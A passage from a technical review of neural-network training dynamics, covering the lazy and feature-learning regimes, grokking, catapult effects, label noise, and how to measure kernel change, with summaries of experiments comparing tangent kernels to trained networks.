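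As the output weights grow, each neuron's overlap ρ with u falls to order 1/√m. The network's fit to the degree-k part of the target is proportional to aρ^k, where a is the common output weight. The linear term aρ stays of order 1, but the quadratic term aρ² shrinks like 1/√m, and higher-degree terms shrink faster. The network therefore keeps its fit to the linear part of the target and loses the rest, which Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning. A rotation-invariant kernel is also limited to the linear part when n is proportional to d.

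The output weights change much more slowly than the hidden weights and the errors, so at any moment the hidden weights and the errors are close to the values they would reach if the output weights stayed at their current size. The first correction to the mean-field limit makes the output weights grow by a constant times t/m, so overfitting takes a time of order m. At a fixed ratio n/(md), a wider network therefore overfits later, though it also has more data.

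### The same network with a lazy start

If the output weights start at γ√m for some constant γ, the network has NTK scaling from the beginning. At times of order 1/m, the hidden vectors have moved by only about 1/√m, and both errors fall as the network fits the linear part of the target. The random initial neurons add some error that the network doesn't remove.

At times of order 1, the hidden vectors move by distances comparable to their length, but they move at right angles to u and gain no information about the target. The training error falls while the test error stays constant.

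If γ is above a threshold, the training error reaches zero in this second period and training ends there. Below the threshold, the output weights have to grow over times of order m before the network can fit the data, and the test error rises as they grow.

### What is proved about the three periods

Most of this picture rests on an approximation in which Montanari and Urbani replace each sample's error, as a function of the weights, with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. They derive equations for this substitute that become exact as n and d go to infinity, then study them for large m by numerical integration and by matching expansions on different time scales. Stochastic gradient descent on real two-layer networks, with d = 200 in one comparison, followed the predictions closely. Their numerical solutions don't determine exactly how long the final transition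 takes.

They proved two results for the original network. With a bounded activation, the gap between test and training error is at most of order

(1 + t)²/√m,

so overfitting can't start before times of order m^(1/4). They also proved that the mean-field equations track training up to times of order (log m)^(1/3). For m = 10,000, these times are about 10 and 2, leaving out constants, whereas the predicted overfitting occurs at times of order 10,000. The proofs therefore support the first period but don't establish feature unlearning.

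### Unlearning on fresh data

Feature unlearning can also happen without overfitting. In *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026) used a fresh batch of samples at every step, so there was no training set to overfit. In their infinite-width limit, all neurons share one overlap ρ and one output weight a.

Suppose the activation and the target have linear coefficients of the same sign but quadratic coefficients of opposite signs. With a > 0, the network's quadratic part has the wrong sign at any overlap ρ. Training can shrink that part by lowering ρ and raising a while keeping the linear part aρ fixed. Imai and colleagues proved that if a starts large enough, ρ eventually falls like t^(−1/3) and a grows like t^(1/3). The proof assumes that a changes much more slowly than ρ, an assumption they support mainly with simulations.

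In this case the test loss keeps falling, but only to the value a lazy network would reach. This result depends on the output weights all starting at the same value. A neuron with a negative output weight and a negative overlap would contribute the right sign to both parts, but no neuron starts this way.

### Grokking as delayed feature learning

The opposite change, from lazy training to feature learning, is one explanation of grokking, in which test accuracy rises long after training accuracy reaches 100%. Power and colleagues discovered the effect in 2022 on small arithmetic tasks.

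*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) reproduces grokking in a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent without weight decay. The target is the square of a single projection of the input, the activation is z + εz²/2, and s = α/m. With many more than d samples but far fewer than d², the initial kernel can't learn this target, but a network that learns features can. The network first fits the training data largely with linear functions, which its initial kernel favours, and the test loss rises. After roughly 1,000 to 2,000 passes through the data, the neurons start to align with the target and the test loss falls. A larger α lengthens the delay, and a small enough α removes it.

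They also varied the labels instead of the network, using the jth eigenvector of the initial kernel matrix as the target. For j = 1, the training and test losses fell together. For j = 70, the test loss fell late, and for j = 100 it never fell. Grokking therefore needs a target that is hard for the initial kernel but still learnable from the available data.

The weights grew during these runs. They also grew in a modular-addition experiment, where a network with 100 neurons was trained to compute a + b modulo 23 on 90% of the 529 possible pairs. Shrinking weights therefore can't be the general cause of grokking.

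### How weight decay ends the lazy regime

In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) studied runs in which weight decay does cause the change. They trained 1,024 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 97, using 40% of the 9,409 pairs, full-batch gradient descent with step size 0.002, and weight decay λ = 10⁻⁴. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, while test accuracy was still near chance. Test accuracy jumped to 100% after about ten times as many steps. Larger initial weights or weaker weight decay delayed the jump.

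Their theory covers smooth homogeneous networks, such as 2-homogeneous ones, whose output scales with the square of the weights. Let the initial weights be r times a fixed vector θ̄, with r large, and let the initial output be zero. After a short time, the weights are approximately

θ(t) ≈ r·e^(−λt)·θ̄.

The weights shrink, but their direction hardly changes. The output is (r·e^(−λt))² times the output of the rescaled weights, so as long as this factor is large, a tiny change in direction can fit the data. The tangent kernel also shrinks by a nearly uniform factor, which leaves the kernel solution unchanged. The network therefore remains lazy even after its weights have lost most of their length.

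This ends when r·e^(−λt) falls to about 1, at

t = (log r)/λ.

For r = 100 and λ = 10⁻⁴, that is about 46,000 units of time. Halfway there, the factor (r·e^(−λt))² is still 100, so the weights only need to change direction by about 1%, relative to their size, to fit the data. At the end, they need a change comparable to their size. Lyu and colleagues proved that for large r, the network is still at the kernel solution at 99% of this time, and that by 101% it nearly satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest weights that fit the data (for classification, the largest margin).

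The time scale is consistent with their experiment. With step size η, weight decay alone shrinks the weights by a factor of e every 1/(ηλ) steps, which is five million steps here.

*Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2025) finds the same transition in diagonal linear networks with random data. Its heuristic calculation gives a transition time of 2(log r)/λ. The extra factor of 2 comes from the weights decaying at rate λ/2 in its equations.

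The solution reached later in training may not predict better than the earlier one. Lyu and colleagues trained a diagonal network on 32 samples from a classification task designed to suit its kernel solution. Test accuracy reached 100% early in training and then fell to nearly 50%, which they call misgrokking.

### Grokking with a fixed kernel

Grokking can occur without a change of regime. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that it occurs in ridge regression, where the features never change. In the simplest case, the target is zero and the initial weights are random. Gradient descent quickly removes the part of the weights that affects the training outputs. The remaining part is orthogonal to the features of every training sample, so only weight decay can shrink it. The test error then falls like e^(−2λt), so a hundredfold drop takes a time of about 2.3/λ. When λ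 is small, the training error is negligible for most of that time.

Xu and colleagues also object that the general theorem of Lyu and colleagues doesn't prove grokking, because weights that satisfy the first-order conditions need not be the smallest ones or generalize well. This objection is fair for general networks, but in one example, where the task is to fill in the missing entries of a low-rank matrix, Lyu and colleagues proved that training eventually recovers the matrix with small error.

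Slow learning of one useful input can produce the same curves without weight decay. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) give a model one weak input that determines the label and d pure-noise inputs. The weights on the noise inputs adjust quickly and fit most of the training labels. The coefficient of the useful input is a product of two weights, and with signal strength ε it grows over a time of order 1/(ε(1 − d/n)). For ε = 0.01, n = 400 and d = 360, that is about 1,000 time units. In this setting, weight decay of 0.001 prevents generalization because the penalty outweighs the benefit of using the weak input.

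*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes training with weight decay as fast convergence to the lazy solution followed by a slow drift to the rich one. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) similarly approximates the late phase as minimizing the weight norm among weights with zero loss, but this approximation doesn't cover the cross-entropy loss common in practice. The weights grow in the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, which doesn't fit that description. The evidence supports delayed feature learning as one cause of grokking, with the delay depending on output scale in some runs and on weight decay in others.

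### Large steps and the catapult effect

Gradient flow can't overshoot, but gradient descent with large steps can, and this can take a wide network out of the lazy regime. A linear network with s = 1/√m shows how. Let its only sample be x = 1 with target 0, and let K be its tangent kernel, the average of a_j² + w_j². A step of size η changes the output and the kernel to

f_new = f·(1 − ηK + η²f²/m) and K_new = K − (ηf²/m)(4 − ηK).

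If ηK starts below 2, the output shrinks to zero and K changes only by order 1/m. If ηK starts between 2 and 4, each step overshoots the target by more than the previous error. The output grows until f² is comparable to m, and K then starts to fall appreciably. Once ηK is below 2, the output can converge. If ηK starts above 4, K grows along with the output, and training diverges.

With 10,000 neurons, a step size of η = 1.5, and initial values of 2 for K and 1 for the output, the output reaches a magnitude of 57 after seven steps. K then falls sharply, and training converges with K at about 0.15. A step size of 0.5 would have left K almost unchanged.

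*The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) calls these three cases the lazy, catapult and divergent phases and finds similar behaviour in deep networks. In general, the lazy phase ends at a step size of 2 divided by the kernel's largest initial eigenvalue. For ReLU networks, the paper conjectures that training can still converge at step sizes up to about 12 divided by that eigenvalue. The growth takes about log m steps, according to *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023). *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) extends the effect to logistic and exponential losses, where it depends on how separable the classes are.

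In the one-sample example, the kernel's collapse shows only that the linearization around the initial weights has failed. Because the kernel is a single number, its collapse isn't evidence that the network learned useful features.

### Label noise

Random errors in the labels can push a network out of the lazy regime by breaking the conservation of layer balance. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, train a linear network on one sample per step and add σ or −σ at random to the target each time. If e is the error on that noisy sample, one step changes ‖w_j‖² − a_j² by

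η²e²·(a_j²‖x‖² − (w_j·x)²).

This is zero in the limit of gradient flow. In a wide network with the usual initialization, a_j is small, so the second term dominates and the hidden weights shrink. The noisy labels make the output weights jump back and forth, and each jump reduces the squared length of w_j by about the square of the jump.

Without label noise, the errors vanish once the network fits its data, and the shrinking stops. Noise keeps e² at about σ² or more, so the shrinking continues. For η = 0.01 and σ = 1, the squared length of w_j falls by about 0.01% per step and halves in roughly 7,000 steps. The shorter hidden vectors can then turn towards the target.

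Zhang and colleagues proved that every neuron leaves the lazy regime after on the order of 1/(σ²η²√m) steps, up to a logarithmic factor. Their criterion for leaving is weak, since a neuron only has to move by more than 1/√m, which is 0.01 for 10,000 neurons. The theorem also requires a step size below C^(−96) for a large constant C, and this bound is about 10^(−29) even for C = 2.

In experiments with ResNet-18, a deep image network, randomly changing 5% to 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels during training raised test accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. This result is consistent with the proposed benefit of label noise, but the experiments don't test the mechanism in two-layer networks.

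### When to stop training

When a network starts by learning features from noisy data, Montanari and Urbani's results support stopping training at the end of the first period. Continuing until the training error is zero makes the network lose the features it has learned.

Early stopping can also help when the kernel changes slowly, as Jacot and colleagues suggested. *The proton structure one mode at a time* (Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway, 2026) applied this to a network with two hidden layers that infers the distribution of quarks and gluons inside the proton. It used synthetic data for 2,968 measurements, so the correct distribution was known. A few leading eigenvectors of the tangent kernel were enough to reconstruct that distribution, and those learned later mostly carried noise.

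Grokking requires more patience. In the modular-addition experiment by Lyu and colleagues, a rule that stopped training after a million steps without improvement in test accuracy would have kept a network with chance-level test accuracy. When weight decay ends the lazy regime, 1/(ηλ) is a rough scale for the number of steps to wait, multiplied by log r if the initial weights are r times larger than usual. Because misgrokking is also possible, it is safer to save checkpoints during training and choose the one with the lowest error on held-out data.

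## Measuring the regime, and what experiments found

Most of the theorems so far concern limits of large width, output scale or dimension. A real network has one finite width and one output scale, and its training loss can fall to zero in either regime. We can find out whether it learned features by comparing the trained network with its starting point, or with a copy that can't learn features. There are four common ways to measure this, and each can give misleading results.

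### How far the weights moved

Let W_t be the matrix whose rows are the hidden weight vectors at time t, and let T be the end of training. The relative weight change is

‖W_T − W_0‖ / ‖W_0‖,

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is cheap to compute, but it can be large when the kernel hardly changes, as in the single linear neuron with a large output weight. If we include the output weights in the ratio, the opposite error is possible, because large output weights can hide a complete rearrangement of small hidden ones.

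The ratio also doesn't measure how useful the features were before training. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, trained recurrent networks with 300 units on neuroscience tasks. Earlier work had found that such networks change more when their initial weight matrix has low rank, and had classed the low-rank networks as richer learners. Chou and colleagues found that the trained networks separated the classes about equally well whatever their initial rank. The low-rank networks changed more because they started with less useful features.

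### How far the kernel moved

The kernel distance compares the tangent kernel matrices K_0 and K_T on a fixed set of inputs. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, define it as

1 − ⟨K_T, K_0⟩ / (‖K_T‖ · ‖K_0‖),

where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. If every entry of the kernel doubles, the distance is zero, as it should be. The relative change ‖K_T − K_0‖/‖K_0‖, which some papers use instead, would be 1.

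The kernel distance can be small even when the features change a lot. Suppose there are 100 inputs in two classes of 50, and each input has similarity 1 with itself. Before training, every pair of different inputs has similarity 0.8. After training, pairs from the same class have similarity 0.9 and pairs from different classes have 0.7. The kernel now clearly separates the classes, but the kernel distance is only 0.008 because the large average similarity dominates both matrices. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) removes this average before taking the cosine, and one minus the CKA is 0.80 in this example.

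The kernel can also change without any learning. *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* describes a network trained on MNIST with strong weight decay and a negligible learning rate. Its accuracy stayed at about 10%, the level of guessing, but the CKA between its last hidden layer's kernel and that layer's initial kernel fell from 1 to 0.20, which looks like strong feature learning. In a more realistic test, training was made lazier by dividing the targets by larger numbers. For divisors of 0.2, 2 and 20, the CKA with the initial kernel was 0.07, 0.04 and 0.05, with no clear trend.

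The paper's own measure compares the last hidden layer's kernel with a kernel built from the network's outputs. It is close to 0 when the hidden layer contains only the directions needed for the outputs. In the same test, its values were 0.05, 0.11 and 0.56, in the expected order. The measure assumes that feature learning produces as few directions as possible, so it could miss learning that takes another form.

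### How many activations stayed the same

For ReLU networks, Chizat and colleagues measured the "stability of activations". For each neuron j and test input x_i, check whether w_j·x_i has the same sign before and after training. With N test inputs, the stability is

(number of pairs with the same sign) / (m·N).

A value near 100% means the linearization is accurate, provided the output weights haven't changed much either. The low end of the range is closer to 50% than to zero. If the inputs are spread evenly over all directions, a neuron that turns by an angle φ changes sign on a fraction φ/π of them. A turn of 18° leaves 90% of the signs unchanged, and replacing every neuron with an unrelated one leaves about 50% unchanged.

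Stability doesn't depend on the sizes of the network's weights. In the earlier example with two orthogonal samples and neurons that were already aligned, stability would be 100%, even though the kernel changes during training. The kernel weights the two samples equally at the start and gives the first twice the weight of the second at the end.

### How closely the linearized network matches

The most direct test is to train the linearized network,

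f_lin(θ, x) = f(θ_0, x) + ∇f(θ_0, x)·(θ − θ_0),

on the same data and compare its predictions on new inputs with those of the original. Comparing accuracies is not enough, since two quite different functions can make the same number of mistakes. Both networks must also have finished training. The linearized network can take very long to fit its data if its kernel matrix has some very small eigenvalues.

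Using the infinite-width kernel instead avoids training the linearized network but adds other differences. In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) compared kernel regression with networks that had 10,000 neurons per hidden layer. They drew 1,000 targets from a Gaussian process whose covariance was the tangent kernel of a network with one hidden layer, and used two thirds of them for training. The root-mean-square error was 0.063 for kernel regression and 0.207 for a network with one hidden layer. They conclude that the equivalence between wide networks and kernels doesn't hold well in practice.

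The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Kernel regression is the best predictor for targets drawn this way, so any departure from it raises the error, whatever the cause. The network trained for 3,000 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.002, which may be too little to fit the components with small eigenvalues. In that case, the gap would be due to unfinished training rather than a change in the kernel.

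### Testing a network by varying its output scale

Since no single number is reliable, it is better to make the network lazier on purpose and see what changes. Multiplying the output by a large constant α does this for almost any network:

1. Save the initial weights θ_0 and train α(f(θ, x) − f(θ_0, x)) with the loss divided by α². Start with α = 1 and check that subtracting the initial output hasn't changed the test error much.
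2. Repeat with α = 0.1, 10, 100 and 1,000, using the same initial weights and data. Stop every run at the same training loss, however many steps that takes.
3. For each run, record the test error, the stability of activations and the centered kernel distance on a few hundred held-out inputs.
4. Train the linearized network to the same loss, or solve the kernel regression with K_0 directly.
5. Plot the results against α and repeat everything with several random initializations.

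At large α, the curves should level off at the values for the linearized network. If the results at α = 1 already match these values, the original network was lazy. If the kernel distance is still falling between α = 1 and α = 10, the original network's kernel changed during training, and the test error over the same range shows whether the change helped.

Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019) ran a test of this kind in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, varying α over 11 orders of magnitude. Their main networks had three hidden layers and learned to sort 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images of clothes into two groups. The output scale of the last layer was s = α/√m. The curves of kernel change for different widths coincided when plotted against α√m, which equals m·s. The same product determines when two-layer networks become lazy, and Luo and colleagues found the boundary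 in the same place in two-layer experiments on MNIST, for layers of equal initial size.

In the lazy regime, the relative kernel change was proportional to 1/(m·s), so a tenfold larger output scale reduced it tenfold. ReLU networks also had an intermediate range in which the change fell only as 1/√α, so reaching the plateau can require a much larger α.

### The experiments of Chizat, Oyallon and Bach

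In the first widely cited comparisons, from 2018 and 2019, feature learning did better. Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks to imitate a teacher network with three neurons on inputs in 100 dimensions. As they added neurons, the test error grew under the scale 1/√m but stayed close to zero under 1/m.

They also fixed the width at 50 neurons, used 1,000 samples, and made training lazier by raising the standard deviation τ of the initial weights. The test loss rose with τ until it leveled off at the linearized network's loss. To check that overfitting late in training wasn't the cause, they also recorded the lowest test loss each run reached.

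In another experiment, every step used fresh samples, so the network couldn't overfit. Small τ again worked well. Large τ left the network in a poor local minimum, which their theorem says can happen when a network has too few weights. For intermediate τ, the loss was still falling slowly when training ended. These tasks suit feature learning because the target depends on only three of the 100 directions, and theory predicts that fixed kernels need far more data for such targets.

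Their experiments with deep networks used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They widened two standard convolutional networks, VGG-11 by a factor of eight and ResNet-18 by a factor of seven, and trained each one normally and in the lazy regime, with α = 10⁷. The stability of activations was 100% in the lazy runs.

| Network | Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
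|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | normal | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11 | linearized | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18 | normal | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet-18 | linearized | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The gaps of 28 and 34 percentage points are large, but the training accuracies show that the linearized networks hadn't fitted their data. Chizat and colleagues traced this to poor conditioning. For VGG-11, the largest 0.2% of the kernel's eigenvalues were about ten times larger than the rest, which fell roughly in inverse proportion to their rank. Images of random pixels gave a similar pattern, so it came from the network rather than the photographs.

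The table therefore overstates what a network loses when it can't learn features. Chizat and colleagues themselves cite a convolutional kernel with a specially designed architecture that reached 77.4%. The kernel comes from *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora and colleagues, 2019), which reports that it was only 6% behind the corresponding finite network. Two other methods with fixed features reached 82.3% and 84.2%. *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) also found smaller gaps, using widened versions of the image network AlexNet on part of the ImageNet dataset.

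### Stronger kernels on the same images

*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) made a more systematic comparison on CIFAR-10, using exact infinite-width kernels as well as linearized networks. The conditioning problem appeared here too. A linearized convolutional network with a final pooling layer, which averages over all positions in the image, was still below 90% training accuracy after ten million steps. Its test accuracy was about 70%, lower than both the infinite-width kernel's and the normally trained network's. Pooling worsens the conditioning by a factor equal to the number of pixels, here 1,024.

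With exact kernels, the winner depended on the architecture:

- For fully connected networks, the kernel beat the trained network even after they tuned the learning rate and weight decay. Averaging the predictions of several trained networks closed the gap, so random variation between runs probably explains most of it.
- For convolutional networks without pooling, the kernel beat the basic network. Weight decay combined with early stopping raised the network's accuracy by 10 to 15 percentage points and put it ahead.
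- For convolutional networks with pooling, the trained network won. Preprocessing the images with a form of whitening brought the kernel to within 1 or 2 points of the basic network, but averages of several networks were clearly better than any of these kernels.

The best kernels for the three architectures reached 62.4%, 73.2% and 84.8%. All three correspond to training only the last layer of an infinitely wide network, as in a random-feature model. The tangent kernels, which also include the effect of training the hidden layers, reached 61.5%, 70.5% and 83.7%, so training the hidden layers without changing the kernel didn't improve predictions here.

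### Small datasets

With few samples, a fixed kernel can be the better choice. Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks*, tested tangent kernels of fully connected networks with one to five layers on 90 standard classification datasets. The average accuracy was 81.95% for the kernels, 81.56% for random forests (averages of many decision trees), and 81.02% for trained networks with NTK scaling. The differences were small but fairly consistent. The kernel was more accurate than networks with the common He initialization on 50 datasets and less accurate on 27.

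They also compared a convolutional kernel with 14 layers to ResNet-34, a deep image network, on small random subsets of CIFAR-10:

| Training images | Kernel | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.3% | 14.6% |
| 80 | 25.5% | 23.3% |
| 320 | 36.6% | 33.2% |
| 640 | 42.6% | 41.7% |
| 1,280 | 48.9% | 49.1% |

The network catches up with the kernel at about a thousand images. Arora and colleagues suggest that the kernel does well on small datasets because its predictions don't depend on a random initialization. This advantage shrinks as the dataset grows, while a network that learns features can use the extra data to improve them.

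### When learning features makes predictions worse

Randomness alone doesn't explain all the results for fully connected networks. Geiger and colleagues averaged the predictions of 20 networks with three hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST, and the lazy average was still better than the feature-learning one. Their comparisons on 10,000 images in two classes gave the following results:

| Network | Data | Better regime |
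|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, handwritten letters | lazy |
| Fully connected | MNIST reduced to its 10 main directions of variation | feature learning |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | feature learning |
| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | unclear, best at an intermediate scale |

All these networks were deep. The ranking may also change with the amount of data. In later work on a convolutional network trained on MNIST, Geiger and colleagues found that the error fell roughly as n^(−1/2) with feature learning and n^(−1/3) in the lazy regime, where n is the number of training examples. At these rates, a hundredfold increase in data reduces the error by a factor of 10 with feature learning and 4.6 in the lazy regime.

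Petrini and Vanden-Eijnden argue that feature learning leaves too few distinct neurons, and they support this explanation with a theory for networks with one hidden layer. When a ReLU network learns features, it behaves as if it had at most about n neurons, each of which adds a crease across the whole input space. A lazy network averages over very many neurons, which smooths out most of the creases. If the target is smooth, any creases that remain are errors.

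They made this precise for random smooth targets on the sphere in d dimensions. The mean squared error falls like n^(−β), with

β = 2 + 2/(d − 1) for the tangent kernel and β = 1 + 3/(d − 1) with feature learning.

For d = 2 the exponents are equal. For d = 5 the exponent is 2.5 in the lazy regime and 1.75 with feature learning, so ten times as much data reduces the error by factors of about 316 and 56, respectively. When the target is rough enough, its roughness limits both methods and the exponents are equal again. The derivation is heuristic and assumes feature learning finds the weights of least norm. In experiments with a constant target and a small penalty on the weights, the exponents agreed with the predictions. Networks that started from very small weights without a penalty became sparse in the same way.

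For images, they propose that the relevant smoothness concerns small deformations, which move each pixel slightly without changing what the picture shows. They measured

R = (average squared change in f under a small deformation) / (average squared change in f under random noise of the same size).

The deformations moved pixels by one position on average. On three image datasets, R was consistently lower for lazy networks, so their predictions were less sensitive to deformations. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because nobody varied the sensitivity independently to see whether accuracy changed. The argument also doesn't explain why convolutional networks become less sensitive to deformations as they learn features, which Petrini and Vanden-Eijnden list as an open question.

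### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers often start from the performance gap between kernels and networks. *Kernel Reboot* (2026) notes that infinite-width tangent kernels can perform poorly compared with finite networks because their features are fixed, and uses kernels of finite networks instead. *Depth-induced NTK* (2025) reports that attempts to apply the usual infinite-width kernel to deep networks either lost accuracy or needed unnatural initializations. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 networks in *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* reached 94.8%. The strongest kernel in the 2020 comparison by Lee and colleagues reached 89.8%, though other researchers had partly tuned that kernel on the test images. A fully connected network in *Decoupling* reached only 55.4%, below the 2020 kernels for that architecture, although the training details differ.

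Other recent work uses small artificial tasks, where it is clearer what a network has to learn. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025), a fully connected network classifies two inputs as the same or different. With feature learning, it reached the best possible accuracy once it was trained on enough different symbols. With an output scale that made training almost perfectly lazy, it needed much more data, and the amount depended strongly on the input dimension. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) trained networks on a continuous version of exclusive-or, the parity of two bits, and left one region of the inputs out of the training data. Networks that started from small weights gave correct answers in that region, but lazy networks did not.

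These tasks, like the teacher networks of 2019, have a simple hidden structure, so we can't learn much from them about how often feature learning helps on real data.

### Different kinds of feature learning

Two networks can both learn features and still end up with quite different representations. Chou and colleagues describe a representation by the cloud of hidden activations that each class produces. Their main measure, manifold capacity, is the number of classes divided by the number of dimensions needed to separate the clouds after a random projection. It is approximately

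(1 + 1/R²)/D,

where R is the radius of a typical cloud relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, and D is its effective number of dimensions. A network can raise its capacity by shrinking either one. With R = 1 and D = 10, the capacity is 0.2. Halving the radius raises it to 0.5, and halving the dimension raises it to 0.4.

In two-layer networks trained on random clouds of points, moderate feature learning reduced both R and D. With stronger feature learning, D fell further but R rose again. Both levels of feature learning count as "rich" training, although they produce different geometry. Chou and colleagues also extended the one-step analysis by Ba and colleagues to classification, for two-layer networks with fixed output weights. They proved that capacity after one gradient step increases with the step size, and that test accuracy increases with capacity. The theorem doesn't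 cover later steps.

Their experiments with deep networks show why the difference matters. They trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 at various output scales to vary the amount of feature learning, then froze the features and trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-100, which has different classes. More feature learning at first improved accuracy on the new classes, but with the most feature learning it fell sharply, even though accuracy on CIFAR-10 remained high. Each new class's cloud of feature vectors had grown in radius, which made the classes harder to separate. In ResNet-18, the clouds spread over more dimensions instead.

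### The cone effect

The kernel's behavior can also change during a single run. In 2020, Fort and colleagues proposed that the tangent kernel of a deep network changes quickly in a first phase of training, and that training becomes approximately lazy in a second. Zhou and colleagues re-examined the second phase in convolutional networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

In their main example, the fast phase lasted about 2,000 steps. After that, the kernel kept moving but appeared to stay within a narrow cone of directions. They call this the cone effect. They measured the kernel's distance from its value at step 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 or 8,000 as training continued. Each time, the distance rose at first and then stayed nearly constant.

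A kernel that fluctuated randomly around a fixed point would produce the same curves. To test whether the late changes matter, Zhou and colleagues trained normally up to some step, then switched to the linearized network until step 10,000. Test accuracy generally increased with later switching, even after step 2,000, which suggests that the late changes are useful. But a later switch also leaves fewer steps for the linearized network, which may train slowly if it is poorly conditioned, so some of the improvement could come from spending fewer steps on slow training.

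Zhou and colleagues also report a run in which the kernel kept changing throughout training, with no clear division into phases. All their experiments used deep networks, so they don't establish whether two-layer networks show the same effect.
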